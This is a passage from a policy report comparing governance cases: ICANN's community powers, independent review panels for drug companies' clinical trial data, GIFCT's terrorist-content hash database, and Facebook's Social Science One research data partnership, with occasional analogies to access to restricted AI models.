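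The petition fell one supporter short of reaching a public forum. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) recorded the failure on 9 June, eight days after ALAC submitted the petition. The minutes of the GNSO Council (2026) give some of the reasons. The registries broadly supported the amendment. Internet service providers had shared ALAC's concerns about delay but feared that the petition would undermine the group redesigning the reviews, which was halfway through its work. The non-commercial group agreed with some of ALAC's points but not with the petition. The registrars had no official position because they had not had time to form one. The chair noted that the council had only seven days to respond.

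The groups that declined to join had quite different interests, so many of them may simply have thought the pause reasonable. The rules are meant to stop a single participant from obstructing the board. But the case also shows a gap in the protection, because the board could postpone the reviews through a standard bylaw without the community's consent, and opponents had about a week to find an ally. ALAC's similar petition in 2025 had also failed.

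Some regular critics still value the process. At an ICANN forum that June, Avri Doria, a veteran participant, said she had taken part in "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community but was very happy that the mechanisms existed (ICANN, 2026). The community may also restrain the board without voting, because directors know that it can remove them. That effect is hard to measure, since there is little record of bad ideas that the board drops early.

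### Who takes part, and who can afford to

ICANN's critics argue that the domain industry dominates it. *ICANN is Broken* reports that the share of participants who said they came from the domain sector rose from 17% at ICANN's 55th meeting (Marrakech, 2016) to 39% at its 66th (Montreal, 2019). This is suggestive but weak evidence, because location affects who attends. ICANN later stopped publishing the breakdown, so outsiders cannot check whether the rise continued.

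The article also estimates that only about 450 of the 1,369 people at the 82nd meeting were in sessions at any one time, and concludes that most of the others had come to do business. The estimate is plausible, but the conclusion is a guess, because people miss sessions for many reasons and hallway conversations can be about policy too.

Voting rules are better evidence of the industry's power than attendance. The GNSO's council votes in two houses, and supporting the ALAC petition required a majority in each. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house, so when they agree, they can stop the GNSO from joining any such petition. *ICANN is Broken* argues that the same structure gives them an effective veto over policies that would cost them money, such as stricter checks on who owns a domain name. But registries and registrars cannot control the Empowered Community alone,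 because the GNSO is only one of its five participants. Their veto made no difference in June 2026, when the business and non-commercial groups did not back the petition either.

Taking part requires time and money that companies can supply more easily than volunteers. The names working group alone held more than 100 calls and meetings. A board member works about 20 hours a week and attends up to six workshops and three public meetings a year, according to ICANN (2026). ICANN pays the travel costs of roughly 225 to 250 community members per meeting. *ICANN is Broken* criticises this travel funding as open to abuse but also calls it vital for users and governments. The funding does not cover the months of work between meetings.

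The appeal process is also expensive, so it is of limited use to small organisations that cannot pay for it. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* claims that an independent review costs millions of dollars in legal fees and often achieves little. In one case, the applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won and recovered $235,000 in fees but still did not get the domains. In another, a claim over .persiangulf lasted eleven years and ended when it emerged that the claimant company had been defunct since 2018. The author is not a neutral source, having fought ICANN over .africa in a case decided before the 2016 reforms.

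Even open participation does not settle whom the participants represent. CircleID's *Who Is “the Community”?* points out that "the community" can mean those who attend, those who vote or those affected by a decision. ALAC describes its constituency as more than six billion internet users, nearly all of whom have probably never heard of it. ALAC's supporters can reply that users are better off with an imperfect advocate that has a vote than with no advocate, and that ALAC was the participant that objected when the board postponed the reviews.

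The remaining complaint is that ICANN makes policy slowly. In 1999 it took about nine months to go from starting work on a procedure for domain name disputes to the first ruling under it. But work on rules for services that hide domain owners' identities began in 2013 and was still unfinished in 2025, and after more than 25 years the community had not agreed on what makes an owner's details "accurate". ICANN's defenders attribute the slowdown partly to having more participants and formal rules today. The industry's veto may matter as much, since both stalled policies would impose costs on registries and registrars.

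Slow policy-making has not stopped the daily work of updating the root zone, because staff can apply existing rules while the community works out new ones. The 2016 plan kept the same staff and procedures and removed only NTIA's check on each change, which the names working group thought added little to security.

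## Drug companies' trial data and independent review panels

Since 2013, drug companies have let outside researchers apply for individual patients' records from clinical trials, and several companies have an independent review panel decide each application. Of the cases from other fields, this one is most like access to a restricted AI model, because a company owns something valuable and sensitive, outsiders ask to use it, and a third party decides. But the companies kept the data and most of the control over which trials to offer.

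### Why companies restrict trial data

A published trial usually reports summary results, such as how many patients improved on a drug and how many on a placebo. Patient-level data record what happened to each participant, including doses, test results and side effects. Researchers can use them to check a company's analysis, look for patients who respond differently, or pool several trials. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), a website that several drug companies share, supplied part of the data for one pooled analysis of epilepsy drugs. According to CSDR's *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020), Sarah Nevitt of the University of Liverpool used the pooled data to make 45 comparisons between pairs of drugs, including pairs that no trial had tested head to head.

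Even with names deleted from such records, someone might recognise a patient with a rare disease from their age, country and dates of treatment. According to CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details*, the British company GSK reduces this risk by giving each patient a new number, removing birth dates and free-text comments, and blanking out ages over 89. It also shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, up to a year in either direction. These changes may prevent researchers from reproducing GSK's results exactly.

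Patients' consent also limits what a company can share. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data*, by a paid member of CSDR's review panel, compared the rules of the 13 companies then on the site. All excluded data that would be hard to anonymise, and ten warned that consent forms might limit new research to the medicine or disease in the original trial.

Companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access to trial data. A competitor could use the records to develop its own drug, and company scientists, like academics, usually want to publish their findings before anyone else does. A London trials unit argues in *Sharing data from clinical trials* that investigators who spent years on a trial deserve a period of exclusive use. GSK refuses requests that have a commercial purpose or pose a competitive risk, and it will not supply data to build an AI model unless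 the researchers make the model and its code public.

### From GSK's website to a shared panel

GSK opened its request site in May 2013. In January 2014 the site became CSDR, with Roche, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and the HIV specialist ViiV as the other founding companies. PharmaTimes reported that the first panel consisted of three academics and a board member of a British research body, and that each company kept its own criteria for listing trials.

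In February 2015 the Wellcome Trust, a large British health charity, took over as the panel's secretariat, which handles applications and supports the reviewers. It appointed a new panel of five, led by Jeffrey Koplan of Emory University. Wellcome's head of policy described the charity and the panel as "completely separate from the companies" in *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed*. Wellcome had its own money and no drugs to sell, so the companies had little influence over it. In 2018 it also became a supplier of data, when it and three other research funders began listing trials they had paid for.

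Wellcome agreed that year to run the panel for a second platform, the non-profit Vivli. Wellcome was still doing so in November 2021, according to a Roche statement in *Fenebrutinib in H1 antihistamine-refractory chronic spontaneous urticaria*, but it later stopped running the panel for either platform. By March 2024, CSDR's *Independent Review Panel* (2024) listed Georgina Humphreys, an independent consultant who had earlier led Wellcome's work on trial data, as secretariat. She now serves both platforms, and Vivli's *Independent Review Panel* lists the same chair as CSDR and largely the same members.

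The change affected the institution behind the panel more than the people on it. Under its *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), Vivli manages the secretariat and pays the reviewers. At CSDR, the software company Anaqua signs the reviewers' contracts on the drug companies' behalf. Platforms that depend on drug companies could probably replace a consultant more easily than they could have replaced Wellcome, though neither platform has reported trying to influence her.

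Companies were also moving from CSDR to Vivli. Around January 2020, 12 companies used CSDR and 11 used Vivli, according to *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*. By April 2023, seven of the 13 companies that had once used CSDR were missing from the list in *ClinicalStudyDataRequest* (2023), and all seven appear in Vivli's records. GSK, which started the original site, has directed new data requests to Vivli since 2023.

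### Johnson & Johnson and Yale

Yale University set up its Open Data Access (YODA) Project in 2011. The first partner was the device maker Medtronic, which wanted two independent analyses of its trials of a protein used in spinal surgery. Medtronic then let other researchers apply for the data. YODA received four requests and approved them all. Medtronic stopped offering the data in 2015 because nobody had requested it since January 2014.

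Johnson & Johnson signed up in 2014 on much broader terms. It agreed to share data from all trials of its medicines except Phase I trials, the small early tests that often involve healthy volunteers. It included older trials, which many companies left out, and later added medical devices and some consumer products.

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how YODA and Johnson & Johnson divided the work. YODA insists on full authority over the release of data, so it designs the application process, sets the criteria and makes every final decision. Johnson & Johnson checks whether it has the data and can anonymise them, and whether it is already doing a similar analysis. Reviewers on both sides do their work without knowing who the applicant is. The company pays the entire cost. Staff from both Yale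 and Johnson & Johnson wrote the paper, so it gives the partners' own view.

Johnson & Johnson's drug business still named YODA as its review panel in January 2025, in a data statement in *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of Ad26.COV2.S co-administered with a quadrivalent standard-dose or* (Tapia-Calle, Aguilar and colleagues). According to *Lisocabtagene maraleucel in follicular lymphoma*, Bristol-Myers Squibb has a similar agreement with Duke University, whose committee makes the final decision on requests within the company's scope.

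| | CSDR | Vivli | YODA, for Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trials to list | Each company | Each company | The company, under a policy covering nearly everything after Phase I |
| Who sets the criteria | The panel's charter, plus each company's own conditions | The panel's charter, plus each company's own conditions | YODA |
| Who can refuse a request | The company first, then the panel | The company, and the panel if the company uses it | YODA |
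| Who pays for the review | The companies | Vivli, which administers the fees for the companies | The company |
| Who supplies the data | The company, after approval | The company, after approval | The company, through a platform it licenses |
| What the public sees | Outcomes and reasons for refusal | Outcomes and reasons for refusal | Approved proposals, reviews and results |

GSK let an independent panel decide which individual requests to approve, but only among those that had already passed GSK's own checks. Johnson & Johnson also handed over the eligibility criteria. Both companies gave up more control than a developer with an advisory council does, because the panel's approvals and refusals are binding. Both arrangements still fall short of multi-stakeholder governance, because panel members serve as individual experts and the researchers who apply have no vote in choosing them. CSDR's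 panel does include one member of the public.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know whether two epilepsy drugs, made by different companies, work equally well in older patients. If CSDR lists the trials, the team submits a proposal. Otherwise, the team must first ask each company to make its trial available.

According to CSDR's *Review of Requests*, the secretariat checks that the form is complete and that the team includes a statistician and plans to publish. The companies then check whether patients' consent covers the study, whether the trial collected the necessary data, and whether the work competes with their own publication plans. Some companies can also veto a request in exceptional circumstances because of a conflict of interest or competitive risk.

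The panel sees the proposal only after that. Under CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), a chair and three other members have 30 days to consider the proposal's scientific rationale, methods and publication plan, the team's qualifications and any conflicts of interest. They can approve the proposal, reject it, or reject it with advice on how to resubmit. The chair settles disagreements. CSDR aims to give a decision about 90 days after submission, and the team cannot appeal.

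After approval, the team's university signs an agreement with the companies, which anonymise the records and put them in a secure online workspace. The researchers analyse the data there and cannot download them, much as users of a restricted AI model never receive its weights. GSK allows 12 months of access. The workspace that Johnson & Johnson licensed offered only certain software and made it hard to add data from elsewhere. Users took a long time to learn it, and it sometimes shut down and lost their work.

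CSDR cut the average time between request and access from 200 days in 2018 to 139 in 2019. For proposals submitted in 2021, the average was 5.5 months, based on only four requests. Roche estimates in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors* that approval alone usually takes two to five months at Vivli.

Some waits are much longer. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a test of the system in which researchers requested data from trials behind drug approvals in Europe. Three of the trials were unavailable through YODA when the team asked in May 2020. YODA invited the team to apply again in March 2021 and supplied the data that October.

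### Requests, approvals and publications

Members of CSDR's panel described its first year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel approved 36 proposals between May 2013 and May 2014, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Data Sharing One Year Later*. By the end of March 2015, researchers had submitted 119 proposals and the panel had approved 83 (*The ethics weathervane*). Applied Clinical Trials reported that a 2016 *JAMA* study by Navar and colleagues found limited early use of CSDR, YODA and a third platform.

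The later totals below come from CSDR's *Metrics* (2024), Ross and colleagues, and Vivli (2026).

| | CSDR, to April 2024 | YODA (Johnson & Johnson), to August 2018 | Vivli, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | 3,072 | 270 | 8,711 |
| Requests | 757 | 100 | 2,233 |
| Approved | 484 | 90 | 1,054 |
| Refused | 26 by companies; 91 by the panel, including advice to resubmit | 0 | 281 |
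| Withdrawn or abandoned before approval | 151 | 7 | 865 |
| Publications | 129 | 12 | 646 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods, and Vivli's categories overlap and add up to more than its total. One of YODA's approved researchers withdrew for lack of resources before signing an agreement.

Approval does not guarantee useful research. CSDR had made data available for 374 requests, about half of those it received, and counted roughly one publication for every three requests given data. At YODA, 11 of the 82 requests with access had led to a publication by 2018, but most of the others were still in progress. Researchers had dropped 19 because they lacked time or could not do the statistics on the secure platform.

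Researchers had requested 68% of the trials listed by YODA, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared their data in advance. YODA's share was higher partly because Johnson & Johnson first listed the trials it expected to interest researchers, then added others when somebody asked for them.

### Does a high approval rate show independence?

CSDR's panel approved 84% of the proposals it decided on, and YODA had rejected none. The panels' instructions make approval likely, though supporters can also read these figures as proof that the panels don't protect the companies. Under CSDR's charter, reviewers do a "high-level review" and look for any reason to reject a proposal, so an ordinary study with a competent team should pass.

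Weak applications also tend to be withdrawn or abandoned before a decision. At CSDR, 134 researchers withdrew or stopped replying during the first checks, more than the panel rejected. Some had probably lost interest and others may have given up after a company's questions, but the totals do not separate the two groups. YODA sent 36 of its first 100 proposals back for revision, and two of those were never resubmitted.

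That level of revision suggests that YODA's reviewers read the proposals critically. Better evidence of their independence is that they rejected none of the 24 proposals, out of 100, that aimed to check published studies. Companies have most reason to dislike these requests, since a new analysis might contradict a claim about their drug. YODA also reported that no researcher had passed data on to others, so its readiness to approve requests had not caused any known leak.

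CSDR's approval rate is weaker evidence of independence because a company must use its veto before the panel reviews a request. The panel learns of a refusal only for information, so it never has to choose between an applicant and a company that objects. By April 2024, companies had formally stopped only 26 requests, two of them for a conflict of interest or competitive risk. CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements* shows that many of the others failed for routine reasons, such as not asking for patient-level data, although four competed with a company's plans to publish.

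Companies have more room to refuse at Vivli, whose charter makes the panel optional for them and lets some decline any request that does not meet their own criteria. The team that tested access to European trials asked Vivli for a study whose data Pfizer had bought. Vivli first reported that Pfizer did not have the data and referred the team to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to them. After the team cleared this up, Pfizer refused access because it thought the proposal lacked scientific merit, even though judging scientific merit is the panel's main job.

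To its credit, Vivli publishes refusals by company and reason, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not do for their cyber programmes. In April 2026, Vivli (2026) listed 25 refusals of studies that competed with a company's publication plans, ten of them by Boehringer Ingelheim. It listed another 15 for a conflict of interest and a competitive risk, including AbbVie's refusal of a study of whether body weight affects how well its drug upadacitinib works in Crohn's disease. AbbVie may have had a good reason, but outsiders cannot tell from a one-line entry, and the charter offers the applicant no appeal.

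### What the companies kept

Companies have the most influence before researchers apply, when they decide which trials to list. By September 2022, researchers had asked CSDR's companies about 1,791 unlisted trials. The companies agreed to share 726 and refused 1,034, or 58%. The panel turned down 16% of the proposals it decided on. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first counts trials and the second counts proposals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the companies' listing decisions block researchers more than the panel's review does.

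The companies also differed widely in how often they agreed to share unlisted trials. GSK agreed to share 216 of 303 and Eisai 6 of 67. Many refusals may have been unavoidable, for instance because another company part-owned the drug or patients had not consented. Johnson & Johnson's reasons are public in more detail. By August 2018 it could share 124 of the 207 unlisted trials that researchers had asked about. Of the other 83, some had finished too recently or still awaited a regulator's approval, and in 11 cases a partner had not agreed. None of the 83 was impossible to anonymise. YODA offers to consider a short case for access to trials outside the agreed scope, but only one researcher had made one.

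Governments can also overrule a panel's approval. US Justice Department rules now restrict the transfer of Americans' health data to certain countries, and Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes how Vivli has tried to help members comply. GSK declines requests from anyone the rules cover for American patients' data and warns that it may report them to the department.

Companies can also leave. A panel's decision binds a company on the request it reviewed, but the company does not have to list its next trial on the same platform, or at all. Medtronic ended its arrangement after one product. GSK moved its new requests from CSDR to a platform where the review panel is optional, although GSK promises in *Our Commitment to Data Sharing* (2025) that an independent panel will still review them.

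## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT, or the Forum) runs a restricted database that helps technology companies recognise terrorist videos, images and documents. Its founders moved a joint project into a separate non-profit organisation but kept control of its board. Drug companies, by contrast, kept their trial data but let outside panels make binding decisions about some requests.

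### From joint project to separate organisation

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Forum in 2017 under pressure from the US and European governments, according to Israel Hayom (2024). On 15 March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and governments pressed technology companies to stop such videos from spreading. That year the Forum announced that it would become independent of its parent companies. In 2020 it hired its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Introduction HR Toolkit*.

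The Forum also set up an Independent Advisory Committee. The interim rules in GIFCT (2021) listed seven governments as initial members, one of them unconfirmed, along with the European Commission, a United Nations counter-terrorism body and at least 12 people from civil society. Governments can join only if they belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states committed to human rights online.

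The founding companies kept control of GIFCT's board. In January 2022, GIFCT (2022) described itself as an "independent non-profit organization" and named the four founding companies as its governing board. Three years later, GIFCT (2025) used the more accurate term "tech-led".

### The hash database

A hash is a string of numbers and letters that a computer calculates from a file. Computers can compare hashes, but nobody can turn one back into the original file. Suppose YouTube's staff find a recruitment film for a terrorist group. They calculate its hash and add it to the database with a label. When someone uploads the film to Dropbox, Dropbox's system can detect the match, and Dropbox decides under its own rules whether to remove the file.

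At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, mostly images, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). It originally covered only groups on a UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The Forum added attackers' own recordings in 2019, then manifestos and branded propaganda after a review in 2021. About 92% of the hashes are now labelled by the type of behaviour shown, and three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Glorification is harder to define than a threat or a bomb-making guide, so companies are probably most likely to include lawful material by mistake in this category.

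Only the Forum and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement may use the database. In its report, the Forum lists 23 companies and services that use it or are preparing to, including Discord, Zoom and Pinterest. Anthropic joined the Forum in 2025 but is not on that list, which consists mainly of services that host users' content.

There are good reasons to restrict access to the database. A propagandist who could search it could keep editing a video until it no longer matched any hash. If anyone could add hashes, a government could flag a protest video as terrorism on many services at once. The Forum lets governments suggest material but not add hashes directly.

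The restriction also makes mistakes hard to find. The database contains no videos or images, so an outside researcher who obtained the hashes could not tell what they represented. Only the companies hold the originals, and they delete them when their retention periods end. A company may then withdraw the hash but does not have to. Members can comment on one another's hashes but have done so for only about 2% of them, and the vast majority of those comments agree with the labels.

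### Who votes, advises, pays and admits

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the Operating Board. Since a 2024 bylaw change, the other members can elect up to two more companies each year, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. If each company has one vote, the founders can outvote the elected members three to two. The board also makes some operational decisions. For example, it must formally agree before members can share hashes of an attacker's live stream under the Forum's emergency procedure.

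The advisory committee's chair sits on the board but cannot vote. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), the board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations. It can still reject them. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), the committee's then chair acknowledged that the board and the Forum may "ignore advice" if they explain why.

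The committee elects its own chair and proposes its own members, and the board endorses them. The terms do not specify what happens if the board refuses. GIFCT's *Governance* page describes a larger role for the board, which "periodically reviews and updates" the committee's composition. The Forum also pays the chair and employs the committee's secretariat.

The board companies provide the operating budget. In 2025 the Forum received about $3.8 million and spent $3.2 million. It introduced compulsory membership dues that year to spread the cost. The annual report gives only one total for all contributions, so readers cannot tell how much the Forum still depends on its founders.

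A company that wants to join must meet six published criteria. It must publicly ban terrorist activity, let users report content and appeal against removals, show interest in technical tools, publish regular transparency reports, commit to human rights and support civil society's work against extremism. The Forum's staff help applicants meet any outstanding criteria and then review the applicants' human rights policies. The staff, existing members and the board confirm the new member.

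The table applies the yardstick to the Forum's published documents.

| Feature | The Forum |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, for membership and for adding hashes |
| Reasons for decisions | Staff tell applicants what they lack; the board must answer the committee's advice |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Detailed rules for advisers; the directors are themselves member companies |
| Seats with votes for those affected | Member companies elect up to two directors; users and civil society have no votes |
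| Appeal to someone else | Users appeal to the platform that removed their content; no outside appeal published for rejected companies |
| Funding that nobody can withdraw at will | No; the budget comes largely from companies, which can leave |
| Outside audit | One-off reviews of human rights and incident response; no regular audit of the hashes reported |
| Protection against unilateral rule changes | None published; the board revised its own bylaws in 2024 |

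Conflict-of-interest rules generally require advisers on the committee to avoid benefiting financially from the Forum or its member companies, but a company may hire an adviser for a specialised project that needs that person's expertise. An adviser could therefore earn money from a company that the committee is supposed to help hold to account.

### Objections and the 2021 assessment

When Rasmussen took over the Forum in 2020, he spent six months hearing from companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. He recalled in *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021) that they advised him to consider the victims of terrorism and also people harmed by efforts to fight it. Those harmed by such efforts could include a political activist whose post is removed because it names a banned organisation. The digital rights group EFF has called the industry-led Forum a key force behind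 the removal of millions of posts that allegedly contain extremist material.

Rasmussen commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan compared the Forum's work with the UN's principles on business and human rights in *Human Rights Assessment* (2021). Between December 2020 and May 2021 they consulted member companies and about 40 other people and organisations, including victims of terrorism and of wrongful removals. The Forum paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control.

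Critics told the assessors that governments might use the Forum to press companies to remove lawful speech. They also warned that official terrorist lists focused too heavily on Islamist groups, so Muslim users could lose more legitimate posts than others. Faster deletion could destroy evidence of war crimes. Some feared "consultation theater", in which the Forum asked for advice without acting on it.

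Another worry was that a few large companies supplied most of the hashes and could spread their own rules across the internet. The assessors found mixed evidence. People familiar with small companies said these companies often lacked automated tools and so reviewed matches by hand. But small companies relied on the database for a much larger share of their removals than large companies did.

The assessors concluded that the Forum was not a "multi-stakeholder initiative" because only companies could make decisions. They defined such an initiative as one where no single group has a majority of votes. They recommended a review after two years to consider giving half the board's votes to companies and half to civil society groups, academics and other experts. They advised against giving seats to governments.

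Even civil society groups were divided over such a board. Supporters expected it to make the Forum more accountable and outsiders more committed to its work. Opponents feared that companies would "capture" civil society directors, who could criticise more freely from a strong advisory committee. This concern is reasonable, but an adviser who keeps that freedom has no vote when the companies disagree.

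In his reply to BSR, Rasmussen divided its 47 recommendations into work already under way, promises for the next six to 12 months, and longer-term proposals. The table shows what happened to the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Reply in July 2021 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Define extremist content by behaviour as well as by group | Under way | Most hashes have behaviour labels |
| Adopt a human rights policy | Promised | Adopted |
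| Require formal board responses to the advisory committee | Promised | In the 2026 terms |
| Have outsiders check the hashes | Longer term | No such check in the 2025 report's account of the database |
| Give researchers access to the database | Longer term | Access still limited to the Forum and members |
| Make members disclose how they use the database | Longer term | Membership criteria require only general removal figures |
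| Review the case for a multi-stakeholder board | In two years | Two elected company seats; no votes for civil society |

The Forum adopted the recommendations that improved its policies and advice sooner than those that would have exposed its members' decisions to scrutiny or reduced the founders' share of the votes. Practical difficulties explain some of the delay, but not why civil society still has no vote. Many countries ban hosting terrorist material, which makes it hard to show researchers the originals, and in 2021 the database still ran on a Facebook system.

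The Forum says the two elected seats reflect BSR's recommendations, but BSR's main proposal was a board split equally between companies and outsiders. BSR suggested adding companies other than the founders as a further option.

### X leaves the board

In 2024 the Forum faced a dispute over one of its founders, X (formerly Twitter). Businessworld's *Tech industry group concerned over extremist content on X* relayed a Sunday Times report that X's seat on the board was causing turmoil. The Community Security Trust, a charity that combats antisemitism, had found that propaganda videos from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were easiest to find on X, where its researchers located some within ten minutes.

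X had left the board by March 2025. According to GIFCT, it also ended its membership in 2025 to focus on its internal safety work. X's *TERREG Report 2025*, a disclosure under European Union rules, still lists the Forum among the organisations X works with. X may have written that passage before it left, or it may still take part in the Forum's public events.

X appears to have left by choice. The Forum's explanation implies this, and the published accounts do not suggest that anyone forced X out, which the advisory committee had no power to do. Since only members may use the database, X presumably lost access to it, and the remaining members lost any new hashes that X would have supplied. Its departure left just three founders on the board until Discord and Twitch joined.

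Membership otherwise grew, from four companies in 2017 to 39 platforms at the end of 2025, including seven that joined that year. But in its report for 2024, the advisory committee noted that many new members were subsidiaries of other companies and that the platforms with the most evidence of terrorist content had not joined, though it recognised that they might not want to. Voluntary bodies tend to attract companies that already take the problem seriously, and the AI standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same weakness.

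The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were on the advisory committee's first list of members but are not on the latest one, which includes Australia, Germany and the Netherlands.

### Two readings of the separation

Supporters can argue that becoming a separate organisation made the Forum better at its work and more open about it. Its staff help companies write policies they might not otherwise write. In 2025, six platforms that worked with the staff made public commitments to human rights, and three published their first transparency reports. Outsiders can read how many hashes the database holds, how they are labelled and what the advisory committee thinks of the Forum's progress. The committee issued 31 recommendations for 2024 and later praised progress on many of them.

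These are real improvements, though the figures on human rights commitments and transparency reports come from the Forum itself. Because companies must meet such criteria before joining, the figures show that membership encourages them to adopt policies, but not that they moderate content better afterwards.

Critics can argue that the new organisation made company decisions look independent. The words "independent" and "multi-stakeholder" appear throughout the Forum's documents, but companies hold every vote, provide most of the money and can reject any advice. Under the definition of multi-stakeholder governance used for the other cases, the Forum is an industry body with outside advisers. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers govern, has the same basic structure.

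But the Forum discloses in its documents who sits on the board, and the advisory committee acknowledges the limits of its role. The companies also never promised to let the Forum decide what they remove. An outsider who reads the rules would not be misled, although a user who hears only that an "independent" body runs the database might be.

Supporters are right that legal separation brought the Forum useful staff and information, but critics are right that it did not bring independent control. A separate organisation can hire people, sign contracts and hold money in its own name, but it is independently controlled only if people who do not answer to the founders can make the final decision. ICANN was a separate non-profit long before its community gained the power to remove directors. The Forum's members can choose two directors, but its published rules give them no power to remove Meta,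 Microsoft or YouTube.

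## Facebook's research data and its Oversight Board

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has twice let outsiders make decisions it used to make itself. From 2018, academics chose which researchers could study its data, and from 2020, an Oversight Board could overrule it on whether individual posts stayed up. The academics chose freely, but Facebook took twenty months to supply the main dataset, which turned out to omit about half of its American users. The board's rulings have been harder for Meta to evade, partly because anyone can see whether it has restored a deleted post.

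### The design of Social Science One

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app built by an academic. Within days, the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily were working with Facebook on a safer way to share data. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe a standoff in which no company will give the same person both its internal information and the freedom to publish without its approval. Consultants get the information but need approval to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but do not get the information.

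King and Persily gave broad access and the freedom to publish to different people. A core group of senior academics, who belonged to the commission of a new organisation called Social Science One, signed confidentiality agreements and could ask about any relevant data, policy or system at Facebook. In return, they gave up the right to publish findings based on what they saw without the company's approval. Other researchers applied to the commission for data on particular subjects and could publish without Facebook's approval.

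The commission had the final say on proposals because it knew which subjects were off limits, such as those involved in a secret lawsuit, and could steer researchers away from them without revealing why. It was also supposed to vouch for the data and to say publicly if Facebook broke the agreement.

Eight foundations with varied politics paid for the research so that nobody could accuse Facebook of buying favourable results. They pooled their money, so no study depended on a single foundation. They had no formal role in approving grants. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, helped organise peer review. Reviewers selected the first proposals "without input from Facebook", according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019).

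Facebook still had a good deal of control. It and the foundations chose the first co-chairs together. It also agreed the general topic and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy or Facebook's legal position or trade secrets. King and Persily argue that no company would take part without such rights. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the design reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but perhaps not for other kinds. Facebook also held all the data, and the commission could not force the company to release it.

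### Twenty months of waiting

In July 2018 Facebook committed to sharing data about the web links people posted on its site. King and Persily expected the work to take about two months. A year later the researchers were still waiting, and the foundations issued an ultimatum.

*Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), published on 27 August, set out the foundations' concerns. The 83 scholars the foundations were funding had only part of the data they had been told to expect, and some could not complete their research. The foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the rest by 30 September. The council paused all reviews but promised to pay existing grants in full.

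The threat was weak because the foundations were paying the academics, not Facebook. If the foundations withdrew, Facebook would be somewhat embarrassed, but the researchers would lose their funding. Facebook and Social Science One thanked the foundations in a joint statement and said the project would continue.

Poynter (2019) reported that a smaller dataset arrived in mid-September, just before the deadline. It covered about 32 million links, but according to Social Science One it showed only how often people had shared them publicly. A researcher could tell that a false story had spread but not how many people had seen it.

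In December the European advisory committee of Social Science One, joined by King and Persily, called the situation "untenable". By then some of the foundations had begun to withdraw. The committee wanted Facebook's leadership to commit to supplying the data. It also wanted independent auditors to verify the data that platforms supplied, since researchers otherwise had to trust that it was complete.

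### The 2020 release

Facebook released the full dataset to 60 researchers at 30 universities on 13 February 2020 (Nayak, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research*, 2020). The dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, including how many people in each age group, gender and country had viewed or shared them. It also showed which links fact-checkers had examined and which users had flagged as hate speech (Axios, *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data*, 2020).

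King and Persily explain in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they spent most of the twenty months negotiating over privacy and waiting for Facebook to build secure systems. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission ruled out research on individual-level data, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, which had just been fined $5 billion, would face the consequences if they were wrong.

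The two sides settled on differential privacy, a set of techniques that hide any one person's contribution to a dataset by removing some values and adding random noise to others. If 137 French women aged 25 to 34 clicked on a link, the dataset might show 120 or 150. The errors tend to cancel out over thousands of links, so researchers can still study broad patterns, but the noise may obscure small groups. Noise can also bias ordinary statistical methods, so King and his colleagues wrote software to correct for it. They likened the result to working with a large sample instead of the whole population.

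Facebook kept its promises to let Social Science One choose the researchers and to let them publish without Facebook's approval, so the part of the design for choosing users worked. King and Persily still ended up asking European and American regulators to protect companies that share data for research, and even to require sharing.

### The missing American users

In August 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the research data did not match figures Facebook had just published about its most popular posts. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the dataset included only about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. Facebook told them that the figures for other countries appeared to be accurate.

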